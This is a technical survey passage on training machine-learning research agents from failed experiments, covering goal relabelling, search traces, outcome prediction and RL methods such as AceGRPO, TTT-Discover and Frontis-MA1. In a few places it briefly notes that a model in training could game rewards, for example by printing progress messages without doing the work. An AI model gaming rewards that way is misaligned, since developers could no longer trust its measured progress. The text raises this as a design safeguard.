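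*AgentHER* first sorts the failures by type and removes runs with serious errors, such as invented observations. It then summarizes what the agent found or did. GPT-4o mini uses this summary to write a new goal and gives a confidence score for whether the run fulfils it. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different developer, checks the goal against the run and gives its own score. Both scores must be at least 0.5, and GPT-4o mini gets up to three attempts.

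If no goal passes both judges, the system can fall back on one for which GPT-4o mini's confidence was between 0.4 and 0.5. In the printed algorithm, the second judge never checks these weaker goals, but a goal with higher confidence is not eligible as a fallback if the second judge rejected it. Human annotators still considered 97.1% of 137 accepted goals valid, compared with 94.1% when the system used a single judge.

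Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs by GPT-3.5 Turbo on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. He trained several students and tested them on 200 other tasks. For the 7B Qwen student, the success rates were:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failed runs with their original goals | 13.9% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| Relabelling with random goals | 20.4% |
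| *AgentHER* | 26.5% |

The gain over training on successful runs alone is 8.7 points on WebArena and 11.4 points on ToolBench, a benchmark of online tools. But random goals also brought 2.6 points on WebArena, so about 30% of the gain there does not depend on the new goal being correct and may come from having more runs to train on. The results are also unusually stable. Ding reports a standard deviation below 0.5 points (one task in 200) across three training seeds, whereas two test runs of the same model in Slinko and colleagues' experiments could differ by as much as 4.8 points.

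The first round used another model's failures. Ding then had the trained student attempt the tasks itself, relabelled its failures and trained it again. The success rate rose from 26.5% to 27.9%, and after another such round to 28.2%. The last gain is less than one task. The share of failures that *AgentHER* could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66.0%, which Ding attributes to a better model failing in ways that are harder to relabel. These two rounds are among the few tests of a method for learning from failures on data the model generated itself, and they suggest that the gains run out quickly.

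For a research agent, suppose the leaf run had ended after step 4, with no medal. A developer could relabel it in several ways:

- "Test whether more weight for rare diseases improves accuracy, and report both scores." The run does this correctly.
- "Show that class weights do not help with leaf diseases." One run with a difference of 0.001 cannot show this, so the judges should reject it.
- "Train a network that classifies leaves with over 80% accuracy." This is true of the run, but almost any first draft would achieve it.

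The last goal is the most dangerous because it is valid. If many relabelled goals are this easy, the student learns to treat a basic program as a complete answer. *AgentHER* prompts GPT-4o mini to make the new goal as complex as the original, but the judges rate only their confidence that the run achieves the goal. A developer could guard against trivial goals by dropping those that an untrained model nearly always achieves.

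Null results should suit this method better than crashes do. In Ding's experiments on WebArena, incomplete runs added 11.0 points and runs that violated a constraint added 9.6. Runs that failed because of a tool error added only 2.0, since a crash leaves little to relabel. A carefully measured null result is a good demonstration of how to test an idea, but it doesn't teach the student which ideas to test, because the new goal already specifies the idea.

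*CORE* (2026) also has a model infer new goals for failed runs, but for agents that operate websites and phones. *AOI* (2026), a system for diagnosing faults in cloud services, instead keeps the goal and repairs the run. In its failed runs, the agent often found the faulty component but applied the wrong remedy, so much of the original run remains usable.

### Training on the whole search

Another option is to keep the original goal and train on the whole run, including the wrong turns. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi et al., 2024) did this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 7 and a target of 34, a search might try 4 × 6 = 24 and 24 + 7 = 31, miss the target, go back, and then find 4 × 7 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34. Ordinary training data would contain only the last two calculations. *SoS* wrote out the whole search as one text, including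 the backtracking, and trained a small model to continue such texts.

The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that simple search programs generated 500,000 searches, only 57% of which reached a solution. The model trained on these searches was 25% more accurate than one trained only on the shortest solutions. Its training data included hundreds of thousands of examples of what to do after a wrong step, which the shortest solutions lack.

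The method has two known weaknesses. First, as *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains, exhaustive searches quickly become longer than a model's context, so Gandhi and colleagues had to use search programs that were less thorough and less successful. That follow-up work adds the correct solution to the search data, so that the model doesn't learn from the exploration alone. Second, *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) warns that a model trained on exploration may search at length even when a problem is easy. Later reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned to search through RL rather than by imitating written-out searches.

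Length is a much bigger obstacle for experiments than for arithmetic. A wrong turn in the arithmetic game Countdown takes a few words, while the median search-tree example in *Frontis-MA1*'s data has about 14,000 tokens, including the parent program and feedback. At that length, a 500-step search would fill 7 million tokens, more than 200 times the 32,768 the developers allowed per example. A developer would have to summarise most steps, and the student model would then train on summaries that were not in the agent's input during the search.

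The quality of the wrong turns matters too. The search programs for Countdown follow a fixed procedure, and they always backtrack for a reason. A research agent may backtrack because it reacted sensibly to a null result or because it misread noise, and training on the whole search teaches the model to do both.

### Learning from the contrast with success

A model can learn how a failure differs from a success instead of imitating the failure. *ReflectRL* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1 answered incorrectly and shows the wrong solutions to a smaller model. The smaller model has to find the error and solve the problem, and RL rewards correct answers. Many attempts include a wrong solution in the prompt at first, but their share gradually falls to zero so that the model learns to solve problems without one.

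A 7B Qwen model averaged 42.4 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0 when trained with the same RL method without the wrong solutions. More than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva, where the score rose from 19.1 to 37.5.

Failed solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 helped the smaller model most, the smaller model's own failures helped little, and those of a weaker model made it worse. Bi and colleagues found that the stronger model's solutions stay correct for longer before the error, so the smaller model can reuse the beginning and has a specific mistake to correct. When they shuffled the solution or showed only its final answer, the smaller model did worse than with no solution. This is discouraging for a model meant to learn from its own logs.

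Results on software tasks are more hopeful. *FC-SWE* (2026) trains a model with RL to retry a problem after seeing its own failed patch and the test feedback. On its second attempt, the trained model solved 19.0% of the problems it had failed on its first, compared with 12.6% for a model trained on second attempts that did not include the first. First-attempt success rates were similar (41.7% and 40.4%), so the model mainly learned to make use of its failed attempts.

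Test feedback may explain the difference from *ReflectRL*. A failed patch comes with test results that the model could not have produced by itself, whereas the model's own wrong solution to a mathematics problem adds no outside information. Research logs resemble the software case because every experiment returns new information. Nobody has yet shown that the same training works when the feedback is a slightly lower validation score instead of a failed test.

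A simpler form of contrast uses pairs of outputs. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer gives the model a better and a worse output for the same prompt and minimises

−log s( β [ log π(better)/π₀(better) − log π(worse)/π₀(worse) ] )

where π₀ is the model before this training, β sets how far the new model may move from it, and s is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better output becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Steps 4 and 5 of the leaf run would make a natural pair, since both started from program 3 and scored 0.888 and 0.902.

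Failures that look convincing make better pairs than obvious ones. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write mathematical solutions that look convincing but end in a wrong answer. They used these as the worse outputs in pairs for training three models that had already gone through RL. For one of them, a 7B Qwen model, the average score rose by about two points. Of the kinds of wrong solutions the paper compared, including ordinary ones from rejection sampling, only the convincing ones improved on RL for all three models. A model learns little from an obvious error because it can already recognise it.

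By this logic, null results should make better negative examples than crashes, since a null result comes from a program that runs and an idea that seemed plausible. But a convincing wrong answer in mathematics is still certainly wrong, whereas the pairs of experiments that are hardest to tell apart also have the smallest differences in score. If two leaf programs are equally good, chance determines which one scores higher, so a developer who selects close pairs mostly selects noise. The two programs in a pair should have similar code but clearly different scores, preferably confirmed by repeating both runs.

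Lowering the probability of a failure also doesn't directly show the model what to do instead. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured, at intermediate points in training, whether pushing a model away from bad outputs also moved it towards the answers it would give at the end. In DPO on general chat data, this happened only late in training and only for prompts from a different dataset. In two common RL methods, it did not happen consistently. The push away from bad outputs mostly worked against the push towards good ones, which may help the model keep exploring. A research agent trained this way might stop repeating a failed experiment without having learned a better one.

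### Predicting the result

All the methods so far have to decide which parts of a failure are worth learning. A model that learns to predict experimental results can use the whole log without this decision. It receives the task, the current program and a proposed change, and it predicts how much the score will change. Training would minimise

Σᵢ | gᵢ − ĝ(Eᵢ, aᵢ) |

where gᵢ is the measured gain of experiment i, Eᵢ its task and starting program, aᵢ the change, and ĝ the prediction. A gain of −0.001 counts as much as a gain of +0.013. If 20 of 200 logged changes brought an improvement, imitation of successes uses 20 examples and prediction uses 200. A predictor that trained only on the 20 would learn that every change works.

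This also avoids much of the ambiguity of null results. The developer need not know whether step 4 failed because of the idea or because of noise, since random errors largely cancel out over many experiments. Faulty code is less of a problem if the predictor sees the code as well as the idea. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the three strongest models predicted worse when they saw only the idea.

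The first attempts to predict research outcomes showed that general knowledge was not enough. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell which of two published research ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Frontier models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than random guessing, even with a tool to search for papers. According to Bansal and colleagues, models fine-tuned on past outcomes get the best results on such comparisons.

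Current models predict engineering results better, even without such training. Bansal and colleagues collected 288 ideas from three models on eight MLE-bench Lite tasks, ran them and asked five models to predict the effect of each. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions shared about half of their variation with the actual results (R² = 0.49). The weakest, Kimi K3, got the direction right for 69% and had an R² of 0.13. Accuracy may be lower on real logs, because Bansal and colleagues balanced the set by asking for half of the ideas to make the score worse, and a deliberately harmful change is probably easier to recognise than a failed attempt at improvement.

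They also conclude that all the models underestimate large changes, because the predictions were smaller than the results. But a forecaster with incomplete knowledge should predict smaller changes than those that occur. A developer using the predictions needs to know how large a change to expect from a given prediction, which can be calculated from the same figures. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1σ, the actual gain is about 0.8σ on average (0.49 divided by its slope of 0.61), so by this measure its predictions are slightly too large.

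Records of earlier experiments, including those that failed, help language models predict the results of new ones. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which took 171,862 H100 GPU-hours, or about 65 each. They gave Claude Opus 5 part of the records from one research setting and had it predict the results of other changes in the same setting. They scored its ranking of the changes by Spearman's correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The average over five settings rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with them. In a test on five pretraining settings, the model predicted results in each setting with records from the other four, which raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

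Wang, Liu and colleagues put the records into the prompt without changing the model's weights, so their result is not yet evidence that training on the records works. It does show that the records contain information a frontier model lacks. Simple statistical methods using the same records did worse in every setting, so the model's general knowledge helped it interpret them.

Unlike most of the other methods, prediction also doesn't need a stronger model to write a solution or judge the steps, because its labels are the gains measured by running the experiments. A frontier model could therefore train on the results of its own experiments without a teacher. The scores would still need to be accurate, because a predictor trained on gamed results learns to predict which tricks will raise the score.

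When most experiments produce null results, a model can forecast scores quite accurately by always predicting no improvement, but those predictions don't help a research agent choose which experiment to run. *TasteVal* (2026) compares models' forecasts of validation scores with two naive rules, one predicting that the next experiment will match the run's last score and the other that it will match the best score so far. The best-score rule has the smaller error of the two. A developer should therefore check how well a model ranks different changes to the same program.

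Finally, a null result applies only to the program that was tested. One of the five pretraining settings, Nanochat, already used Muon, a method for updating a network's weights during training. A statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text, based on records from the other settings, where similar changes had mostly helped. The variant made the model worse by 0.036. The opposite error can occur when a change that did not help a strong program would have helped a weaker one. If the log does not store the starting program with each result, a model trained on it cannot learn how a change's effect depends on that program.

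## Reinforcement learning on the agent's own experiments

RL is the most direct way for a model to learn from its own runs, because training reinforces attempts based only on their measured results. It doesn't need a teacher to write solutions or a critic to judge which steps of a failed attempt were sound.

However, RL needs new attempts after every update. In mathematics, a program can check each answer almost instantly, but a research agent's attempt is itself a program that may train a network for minutes or hours. Many of these programs crash without producing a score, and the scores from the rest may measure accuracy on one task and prediction error on another.

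### Slow experiments

RL systems usually run many programs in parallel and update the model with whichever results have arrived. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) found that this pushes a model towards programs that finish quickly. On a text classification task from MLE-bench, their model settled on a simple linear method that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64, although slower methods did better.

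Suppose one worker runs only a linear classifier, which takes 1 minute and has an advantage of +0.01. Another runs only a neural network, which takes 30 minutes and has an advantage of +0.02. After an hour, the classifier has contributed 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 to the update and the network 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The model gets fifteen times as much encouragement to write the worse program. Yang and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each attempt's contribution by its running time Δt:

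Δt × advantage × ∇ log π(program)

The contributions then become 0.6 and 1.2, so the network is reinforced twice as strongly, in line with its advantage. With this change, the model found gradient boosting, a slower method with a higher score. Its programs still became faster during training, so the correction did not fully remove the effect.

The correction suits systems in which fast programs return more results, for example because slow ones hit a time limit. If each worker finishes its program before starting another, and the system uses every result, fast and slow programs already appear in the results as often as the model writes them. Multiplying by running time would then favour slow programs just for being slow.

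A system can also wait for all programs to finish before each update, but then the slowest one holds up the rest. As a compromise, the RL system in *Frontis-MA1* collects sixteen attempts at the same prompt and sends the group to training as soon as all sixteen have finished, without waiting for other groups. Over 40 matched steps, the average time per step fell from 97.0 to 50.8 minutes. Fast and slow attempts within a group still count equally. In two runs that the developers checked, tasks with quick programs did not crowd out the others, and the number of steps on each task stayed within two of the median.

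SandMLE, from *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026), shortens the experiments. It trains agents on small synthetic tasks, because a program for an ordinary task takes nearly 200 seconds on average. At that speed, one machine would need 59 days to run 25,600 programs, the number in each of two projects described below. At 10 seconds per program, it would need three days. However, the scores are likely to be noisier. With 100 test examples, an accuracy near 0.89 has a sampling error of about 0.03, six times the error in the leaf task. Simple models also tend to do better than complex ones on small datasets, so an agent might learn preferences that do not carry over to larger datasets.

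### When every attempt fails

The most common RL method in this field is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If all eight attempts at the leaf task earn the same reward, whether they all crash and earn 0 or all earn 0.9, every rᵢ equals the mean and every advantage is 0. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The model then does not change, however much compute the eight runs used.

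The model therefore learns from failed attempts by comparing their rewards with those of other attempts. If one attempt earns 0.9 and seven crash, the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each crash has an advantage of −0.38. Training makes the model less likely to produce the text of the crashed programs, including the lines that were correct. The error message does not affect this update, because the formula uses only the reward.

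On hard tasks, every attempt in most groups fails, which leaves no contrast to learn from. If an attempt succeeds 2% of the time, all the attempts fail in 85% of groups of eight and 72% of groups of sixteen. This limits what a weak model can learn by RL. Yang and colleagues chose their twelve test tasks from those on which the untrained model, Qwen2.5-3B, produced at least one valid solution in 128 attempts, because RL could not have made progress otherwise.

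They also gave partial credit to programs that failed late. A frozen copy of the model adds print statements to each program before it runs, such as one reporting that the data have loaded. A program that fails completely scores −10, and each expected message in its output adds 0.1. A program that loads its data before crashing scores slightly higher than one that cannot import its libraries, so the model can still learn from a group of programs that all crash. The copy has to be frozen because a model in training could learn to print the messages without doing the work.

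A program that runs to the end gets its real score instead, usually between −1 and 1. The gap of about 10 between failure and success is so large that partial credit matters mainly when no program runs to the end. In the experiments, partial credit made average scores rise faster. Without it, training runs more often failed to produce any valid program for an image task on plant diseases.

*ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tunes the model on deliberately varied examples to make its attempts at the same task differ more, a method it calls exploration-enriched fine-tuning. It then trains the model with RL on single steps instead of complete runs, using nine machine learning tasks. Training on single steps saves time because an update needs only one new experiment per attempt instead of a whole sequence.

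### A small model against large ones

Yang and colleagues compared their trained 3-billion-parameter model with much larger models that used a scaffold but had no further training. They report that the small model had the best result on 8 of 12 Kaggle tasks and beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% on average. Their results table shows it in first place on only 7, because Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.939 on one tabular task and the small model scored 0.913. Some of its leads are large, such as on a leaf classification competition, where its error was 0.124, compared with 0.436 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

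The comparison favours the small model in two ways. Its reward was the score on the competition's hidden test labels, which the large models could not see while they worked. The reported result is also the best of 128 programs according to those same labels, so it includes some luck.

Training also took one to three days on eight GPUs per task and produced a separate model for each one. The experiment shows that a small model can become good at one competition by practising it, but nobody tested the model on a task it had not trained on, so we don't know whether it became a better research agent.

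### Turning old attempts into new tasks

A model can learn from fixing a crashed program, even though the program is a poor example to imitate. *AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores every program that the model writes during training, along with its result, as a possible starting point for later attempts. A program that crashed becomes a debug task that includes the error message, and a valid program becomes an improve task in which the model tries to beat its score.

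In the leaf run, the out-of-memory error at step 2 would become a debug task, and the model might later make eight attempts to repair it. A group in which all attempts crash produces no update, but it still adds eight debug tasks to the collection, some of which the model may be able to solve.

The collection grows much faster than the model can use it, so the system has to choose. It estimates how much each starting point can still teach from the rewards of the most recent group of attempts:

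P = standard deviation × (1 − mean)

(The method also caps the standard deviation.) With invented rewards, the formula gives:

| Eight attempts from one starting point | Mean | Standard deviation | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four crash, four earn 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Four earn 0.94, four earn 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

Starting points with a high P come up more often, unless the model has practised them very recently. This rule steers practice towards tasks that the model can solve sometimes but not always. However, it does not distinguish variation caused by better ideas from variation caused by chance. For example, a program that sometimes finishes just before the time limit and sometimes just after it would get a high P.

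The experiments used 134 Kaggle-style tasks, none of them from MLE-bench, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training consisted of 400 steps with eight attempts at each of eight tasks, or 25,600 programs. Cai, Liu and colleagues then measured the share of MLE-bench Lite tasks on which each version won a medal:

| Training | Medals |
|---|---|
| None | 27.27% |
| SFT on successful steps from the RL run | 36.36% |
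| Ordinary GRPO | 34.85% |
| *AceGRPO* without stored starting points | 45.45% |
| *AceGRPO* without selection by P | 42.73% |
| Full *AceGRPO* | 51.52% |

The overall gain of 24 percentage points is about four times its standard error over the three evaluation runs. The effects of the two components are less certain. Removing either one reduces the gain by 6 to 9 points, which is close to one standard error if the reduced versions vary as much as the full version.

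SFT on 14,000 of the model's own successful attempts from RL raised its score by 9 points without a separate teacher. But the later attempts came from versions that RL had already improved, so the original model was partly learning from stronger versions of itself. Ordinary GRPO did no better than SFT. RL outperformed SFT only with the stored starting points, the selection rule or both.

Much of the gain again came from basic competence. Training cut the average number of steps to a first valid submission from 18.5 to 3.7 and raised the share of tasks with a valid submission from 85% to 100%. But the trained model also kept winning medals throughout the 12-hour runs, whereas the original mostly stopped progressing after six hours.

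Training on single steps credits each attempt only for its own result, not for what it makes possible later. Step 2 of the leaf run, which introduced a larger network and crashed, would receive a reward of 0, and the repair in step 3 would get all the credit. In *Frontis-MA1*'s fine-tuning data, such a crash can be kept as a good example because later steps build on its idea, but step-wise RL has no equivalent. A model trained with step-wise RL may learn to avoid ambitious changes that rarely work on the first try.

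### Comparing scores across tasks

RL also requires a common scale for different metrics, because an improvement of 0.01 may be large on one task and trivial on another. This hardly matters if a developer trains a separate model for each task, as Yang and colleagues did, but a general research agent has to learn from many tasks at once.

Cai, Liu and colleagues base the reward on the share of human competitors that a submission would have beaten. For an improve task, the reward combines this share with the fraction of the remaining gap to 100% that the new program closes. A program that goes from beating 80% of people to beating 90% closes half of the gap. If both parts count equally, its reward is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70. A null result that stays at 80% gets 0.40, and a crash gets 0. The reward therefore favors a valid but unhelpful experiment over a crash, which is reasonable. However,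 the method needs a leaderboard for every task.

More than half of the 5,758 tasks built for *Frontis-MA1* come from ordinary datasets, not competitions. The developers could still use the theoretical limits of each metric, such as 0 and 1 for accuracy, but good programs would then have nearly identical rewards. The developers therefore use a moving range based on the scores that the model has actually achieved. B is the best score so far and S the sixteenth best, and

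reward = (score − W) / (B − W), where W = S − 0.25 × (B − S)

Scores below W earn 0, and the full formula can also raise the reward to a power. Suppose the best leaf program so far has an accuracy of 0.902 and the sixteenth best has 0.882, which puts W at 0.877. A group of four attempts would then have these rewards and GRPO advantages:

| Attempt | Reward on a fixed range of 0 to 1 | Advantage | Reward on the moving range | Advantage |
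|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 0.871 | 0.871 | +0.53 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 0.889 | 0.889 | +0.58 | 0.48 | +0.27 |
| 0.902 | 0.902 | +0.62 | 1.00 | +1.53 |

On the fixed range, the crash is so far below the other attempts that they look almost equally good, and the model learns mainly not to crash. On the moving range, the model learns to prefer the best program. The range moves up as the model improves, so a program that once earned a good reward eventually earns none. In this example, the working program that scored 0.871 already earns no more reward than a crash.

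The narrower range also magnifies noise. A sampling error of 0.005 in accuracy becomes 0.2 on the new scale, more than a third of the difference between 0.48 and 1.00.

### Rewarding the best attempt

An agent that tries hundreds of programs and submits one needs an excellent program more than a good average. Suppose one model always scores 0.8, while another scores 1.0 one time in ten and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.55. Ordinary RL maximizes average reward, so it would favor the first model, but the second has an 88% chance of at least one perfect score in twenty attempts.

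TTT-Discover, the method that Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trains for the best result. Its objective, in the notation of *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), is

J = (1/β) log E[exp(β × reward)]

where E is the average over the model's attempts and β is the weighting strength. When β is close to 0, J is the average reward, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. At β = 5, the steady model scores 0.80 and the erratic one 0.65. At β = 20, the steady model still scores 0.80, but the erratic one scores 0.88.

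*Frontis-MA1* adopts the same principle. The advantage of attempt i compares its weight with the average weight of the other attempts in its group:

Aᵢ = exp(β rᵢ) / (average of exp(β rⱼ) over the other attempts) − 1

For four attempts with rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, this gives:

| Reward | Group normalisation (GRPO) | Upper-tail weighting, β = 5 | Upper-tail weighting, β = 7.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
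| 0.2 | −1.41 | −0.97 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.47 | −0.85 | −0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 1.09 | 3.24 | 5.28 |

Under group normalisation, the programs with rewards of 0.9 and 1.0 get similar advantages. With β = 5, the best program's advantage is five times that of the second best. Failures matter less, because no advantage can fall below −1. A program with a reward of 0.5 gets almost as low an advantage as one with 0.2, so the model learns little about the difference between a poor result and a mediocre one.

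Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a large β makes early training unstable, while a small β later produces advantages close to zero because the remaining improvements are tiny. Both projects therefore adjust β automatically during training. *Frontis-MA1* sets β so that the weights are as concentrated as they would be if half of the attempts shared them equally. For the four rewards above, this gives the β of 7.9 in the last column.

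With this rule, scaling up all rewards in a group by the same factor has no effect because β shrinks to compensate. The moving range still has an effect because a crash stays at 0 while the working programs spread out above it, and because scores below the range drop to 0. If all rewards are equal, the formula again gives every attempt an advantage of 0.

The rule overweights lucky programs when scores are noisy. Suppose sixteen leaf programs are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise. By a rough calculation, the luckiest gets an advantage of about 7 under upper-tail weighting and 1.9 under group normalisation. β adapts to the size of the differences, so the advantage would be just as large if the noise were tiny. These errors partly cancel out over many groups, but noise affects each update much more than it would under GRPO.

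An occasional excellent program is also less useful if noisy validation scores lead the agent to submit a different one, as happened in Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments. Weighting a few of the best programs heavily may also reduce the variety of ideas the model tries.

### TTT-Discover's results

Yuksekgonul and colleagues use this objective for problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as improving a mathematical bound or writing a faster GPU kernel (a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor). They train a model on a single problem as it tries to solve it. Their goal is to find the best solution they can during training, and they do not expect the trained model to be useful for anything else.

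Each run has 50 training steps with 512 attempts per step. Many attempts start from an earlier solution. The system favours starting points that have led to a very good solution at least once and those it has rarely tried. With OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, a run costs about $500. The main comparison is with the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without training:

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Best of 25,600 without training | TTT-Discover |
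|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 GPU, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| TriMul kernel on an A100 GPU, microseconds (lower) | 4,531 | – | 9,220 | 2,198 |

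TTT-Discover set a new record on four of the five rows. The improvements to the two bounds are small, but anyone can verify them exactly. On the Erdős problem, even the untrained model beat the earlier AI record, so the number of attempts explains part of the success. The kernels are clearer evidence that learning helped. The untrained model's best H100 kernel was nearly four times slower than the human record, while TTT-Discover's was 15% faster than that record. On a second kernel competition, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human.

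The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the untrained model started every attempt from scratch, while TTT-Discover could build on earlier solutions. OpenEvolve, a search program that also reuses solutions but leaves the model unchanged, is a closer control. With the same number of attempts, it reached 0.380965 on the Erdős problem and 1.50719 on the first inequality, both worse than TTT-Discover's results. But OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many answers were cut off.

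More training on a single problem does not always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that on programming tasks with detailed rewards, ordinary GRPO reached its best result after one or two steps and then got worse, even with a lower learning rate. This experiment had only 320 attempts and used neither upper-tail weighting nor earlier solutions as starting points, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the result. The paper suggests that training saturates quickly when rewards are detailed, whereas problems with rare successes need longer exploration.

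*Surprisal-Guided Selection* also objects that TTT-Discover lacks a comparison with untrained sampling at equal compute. Yuksekgonul and colleagues matched the number of attempts, but training uses extra compute that could have been used for more untrained attempts.

The most important difference from machine learning research is probably the exactness of the rewards. A mathematical bound is either correct or not, and repeated measurements of a kernel's speed vary little on stable hardware. The top scorer among 25,600 such results is therefore usually the best one, whereas the highest of 25,600 validation scores would be partly due to luck.

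### Frontis-MA1 on MLE-bench Lite

*Frontis-MA1* combines these ideas in a general model. The model is first fine-tuned, mostly on GLM-4.7's runs, and then trained with RL on single steps. Half of the prompts are for writing a new draft, and the rest are split almost equally between improving, debugging and combining programs. Like *AceGRPO*, the system chooses starting programs partly by how much results varied across earlier attempts that started from them.

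The developers then tested the model before and after this training in the same scaffold, which searches over program versions. Each task had 12 hours on one consumer graphics card, and each result averages three runs:

| Model in the same scaffold | Medals on MLE-bench Lite | Share of human competitors beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before training | 39.39% | 58% |
| *Frontis-MA1*, 35 billion parameters | 60.61% | 76% |
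| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before training | 34.85% | 56% |
| *Frontis-MA1*, 30 billion parameters | 53.03% | 71% |
| GLM-4.7, the main teacher | 51.52% | 65% |

The larger model won 40 medals in 66 attempts, up from 26 before training. The 14 additional medals came from all five kinds of data in the benchmark, including four each for text and audio. The smaller model also gained 12 medals, so the result is unlikely to depend on one lucky choice of base model.

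Improvements to the scaffold also raised performance. *Frontis-MA1* won medals in 53.03% of attempts with an earlier search scaffold and in 71.21% with an enhanced version, which searches in parallel and adds general advice drawn from public competition material. The developers had removed everything related to MLE-bench from that material. The higher score is close to the 72.73% that GPT-5.6 Sol reached with OpenAI's Codex, but the two models used different scaffolds. Most of the other models in the table of results could also have benefited from the enhanced scaffold, as GLM-5.2 did when it rose from 62.12% to 66.67%.

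### Transfer to NatureBench Lite

The developers also tested the larger model on NatureBench Lite, ten tasks from papers in *Nature* and related journals. An agent gets the data but not the paper's method and tries to match the published result within four hours. In the same scaffold, the base model matched the published result on five tasks and *Frontis-MA1* on seven. *Frontis-MA1* beat the published result by more than 10% on three tasks, compared with two for the base model.

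These differences are two tasks and one task, so they are weak evidence of transfer. Changing the scaffold had a larger effect than training the model. The base model matched two published results with the earlier search scaffold and five with the new one. Several general-purpose agents did better than *Frontis-MA1*, and three matched all ten results.

The tasks still fall short of open-ended research. They have fixed data and a hidden grader, as in a Kaggle competition, so the agent does not have to decide which question is worth studying. The developers acknowledge that their reward measures a solution's score and gives little indication of whether a research direction is promising.

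### How much did RL contribute?

The gain from 39.39% to 60.61% reflects both fine-tuning and RL, and the benchmark comparison does not separate their effects. When the developers compared versions of the RL stage, the best reward in each group rose more with upper-tail weighting and the moving range together than with their earlier reward. This supports the combination but does not show what either part contributed, or how the model would have performed with fine-tuning alone.

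*Frontis-MA1* won six more medals than its teacher, GLM-4.7, in the same scaffold, so it did more than reproduce the teacher's average performance. RL may explain the difference, but so may the selection of the fine-tuning data, since a student that imitates only its teacher's best attempts can become more reliable than the teacher. The 35-billion-parameter model may also have had abilities that GLM-4.7 lacked. The smaller model won only one more medal than the teacher.

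A comparison with *AceGRPO* is more informative because both projects trained the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Cai, Liu and colleagues applied RL without first training the model to imitate a stronger one, and reached 51.52% on MLE-bench Lite. *Frontis-MA1* used both imitation and RL, and reached 53.03%. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different scaffolds, tasks and hardware, and the untrained model scored 27.27% in one and 34.85% in the other. But it suggests that a model can get most of the way to this level by practising on its own experiments, as long as it has tasks with trustworthy graders.

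*Frontis-MA1* argues that a teacher remains useful because RL mainly makes a model choose its existing good solutions more often, while a teacher can show it solutions it would never have tried. The strongest models have no such teacher, so their developers need another way to make some attempts at the hardest tasks score higher than others, such as partial credit or an easier starting point.

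## Learning which experiments to try

Most of the gains so far came from carrying out experiments better. Trained agents crashed less often, reached a valid submission sooner and repaired more of their errors. Choosing which experiment to run is a different skill. In step 4 of the leaf run, the agent implemented new class weights correctly, but they did not help. Better programming would not have changed that result, but an agent with a better sense of what works might have gone straight to higher resolution.

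Past results can inform this choice in two ways. A developer can put them in the prompt for the model to read before it proposes the next experiment, or train the model on them so that it proposes better experiments without reading them. Training can draw on more experiments than fit in a prompt, but a wrong lesson is much harder to find and remove from a trained model than from a prompt. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) tests both methods on the same two research problems.

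### An executor for ideas

Si and colleagues split the research agent into two parts. A model called the ideator describes an idea in plain language, and an automated executor turns the idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score.

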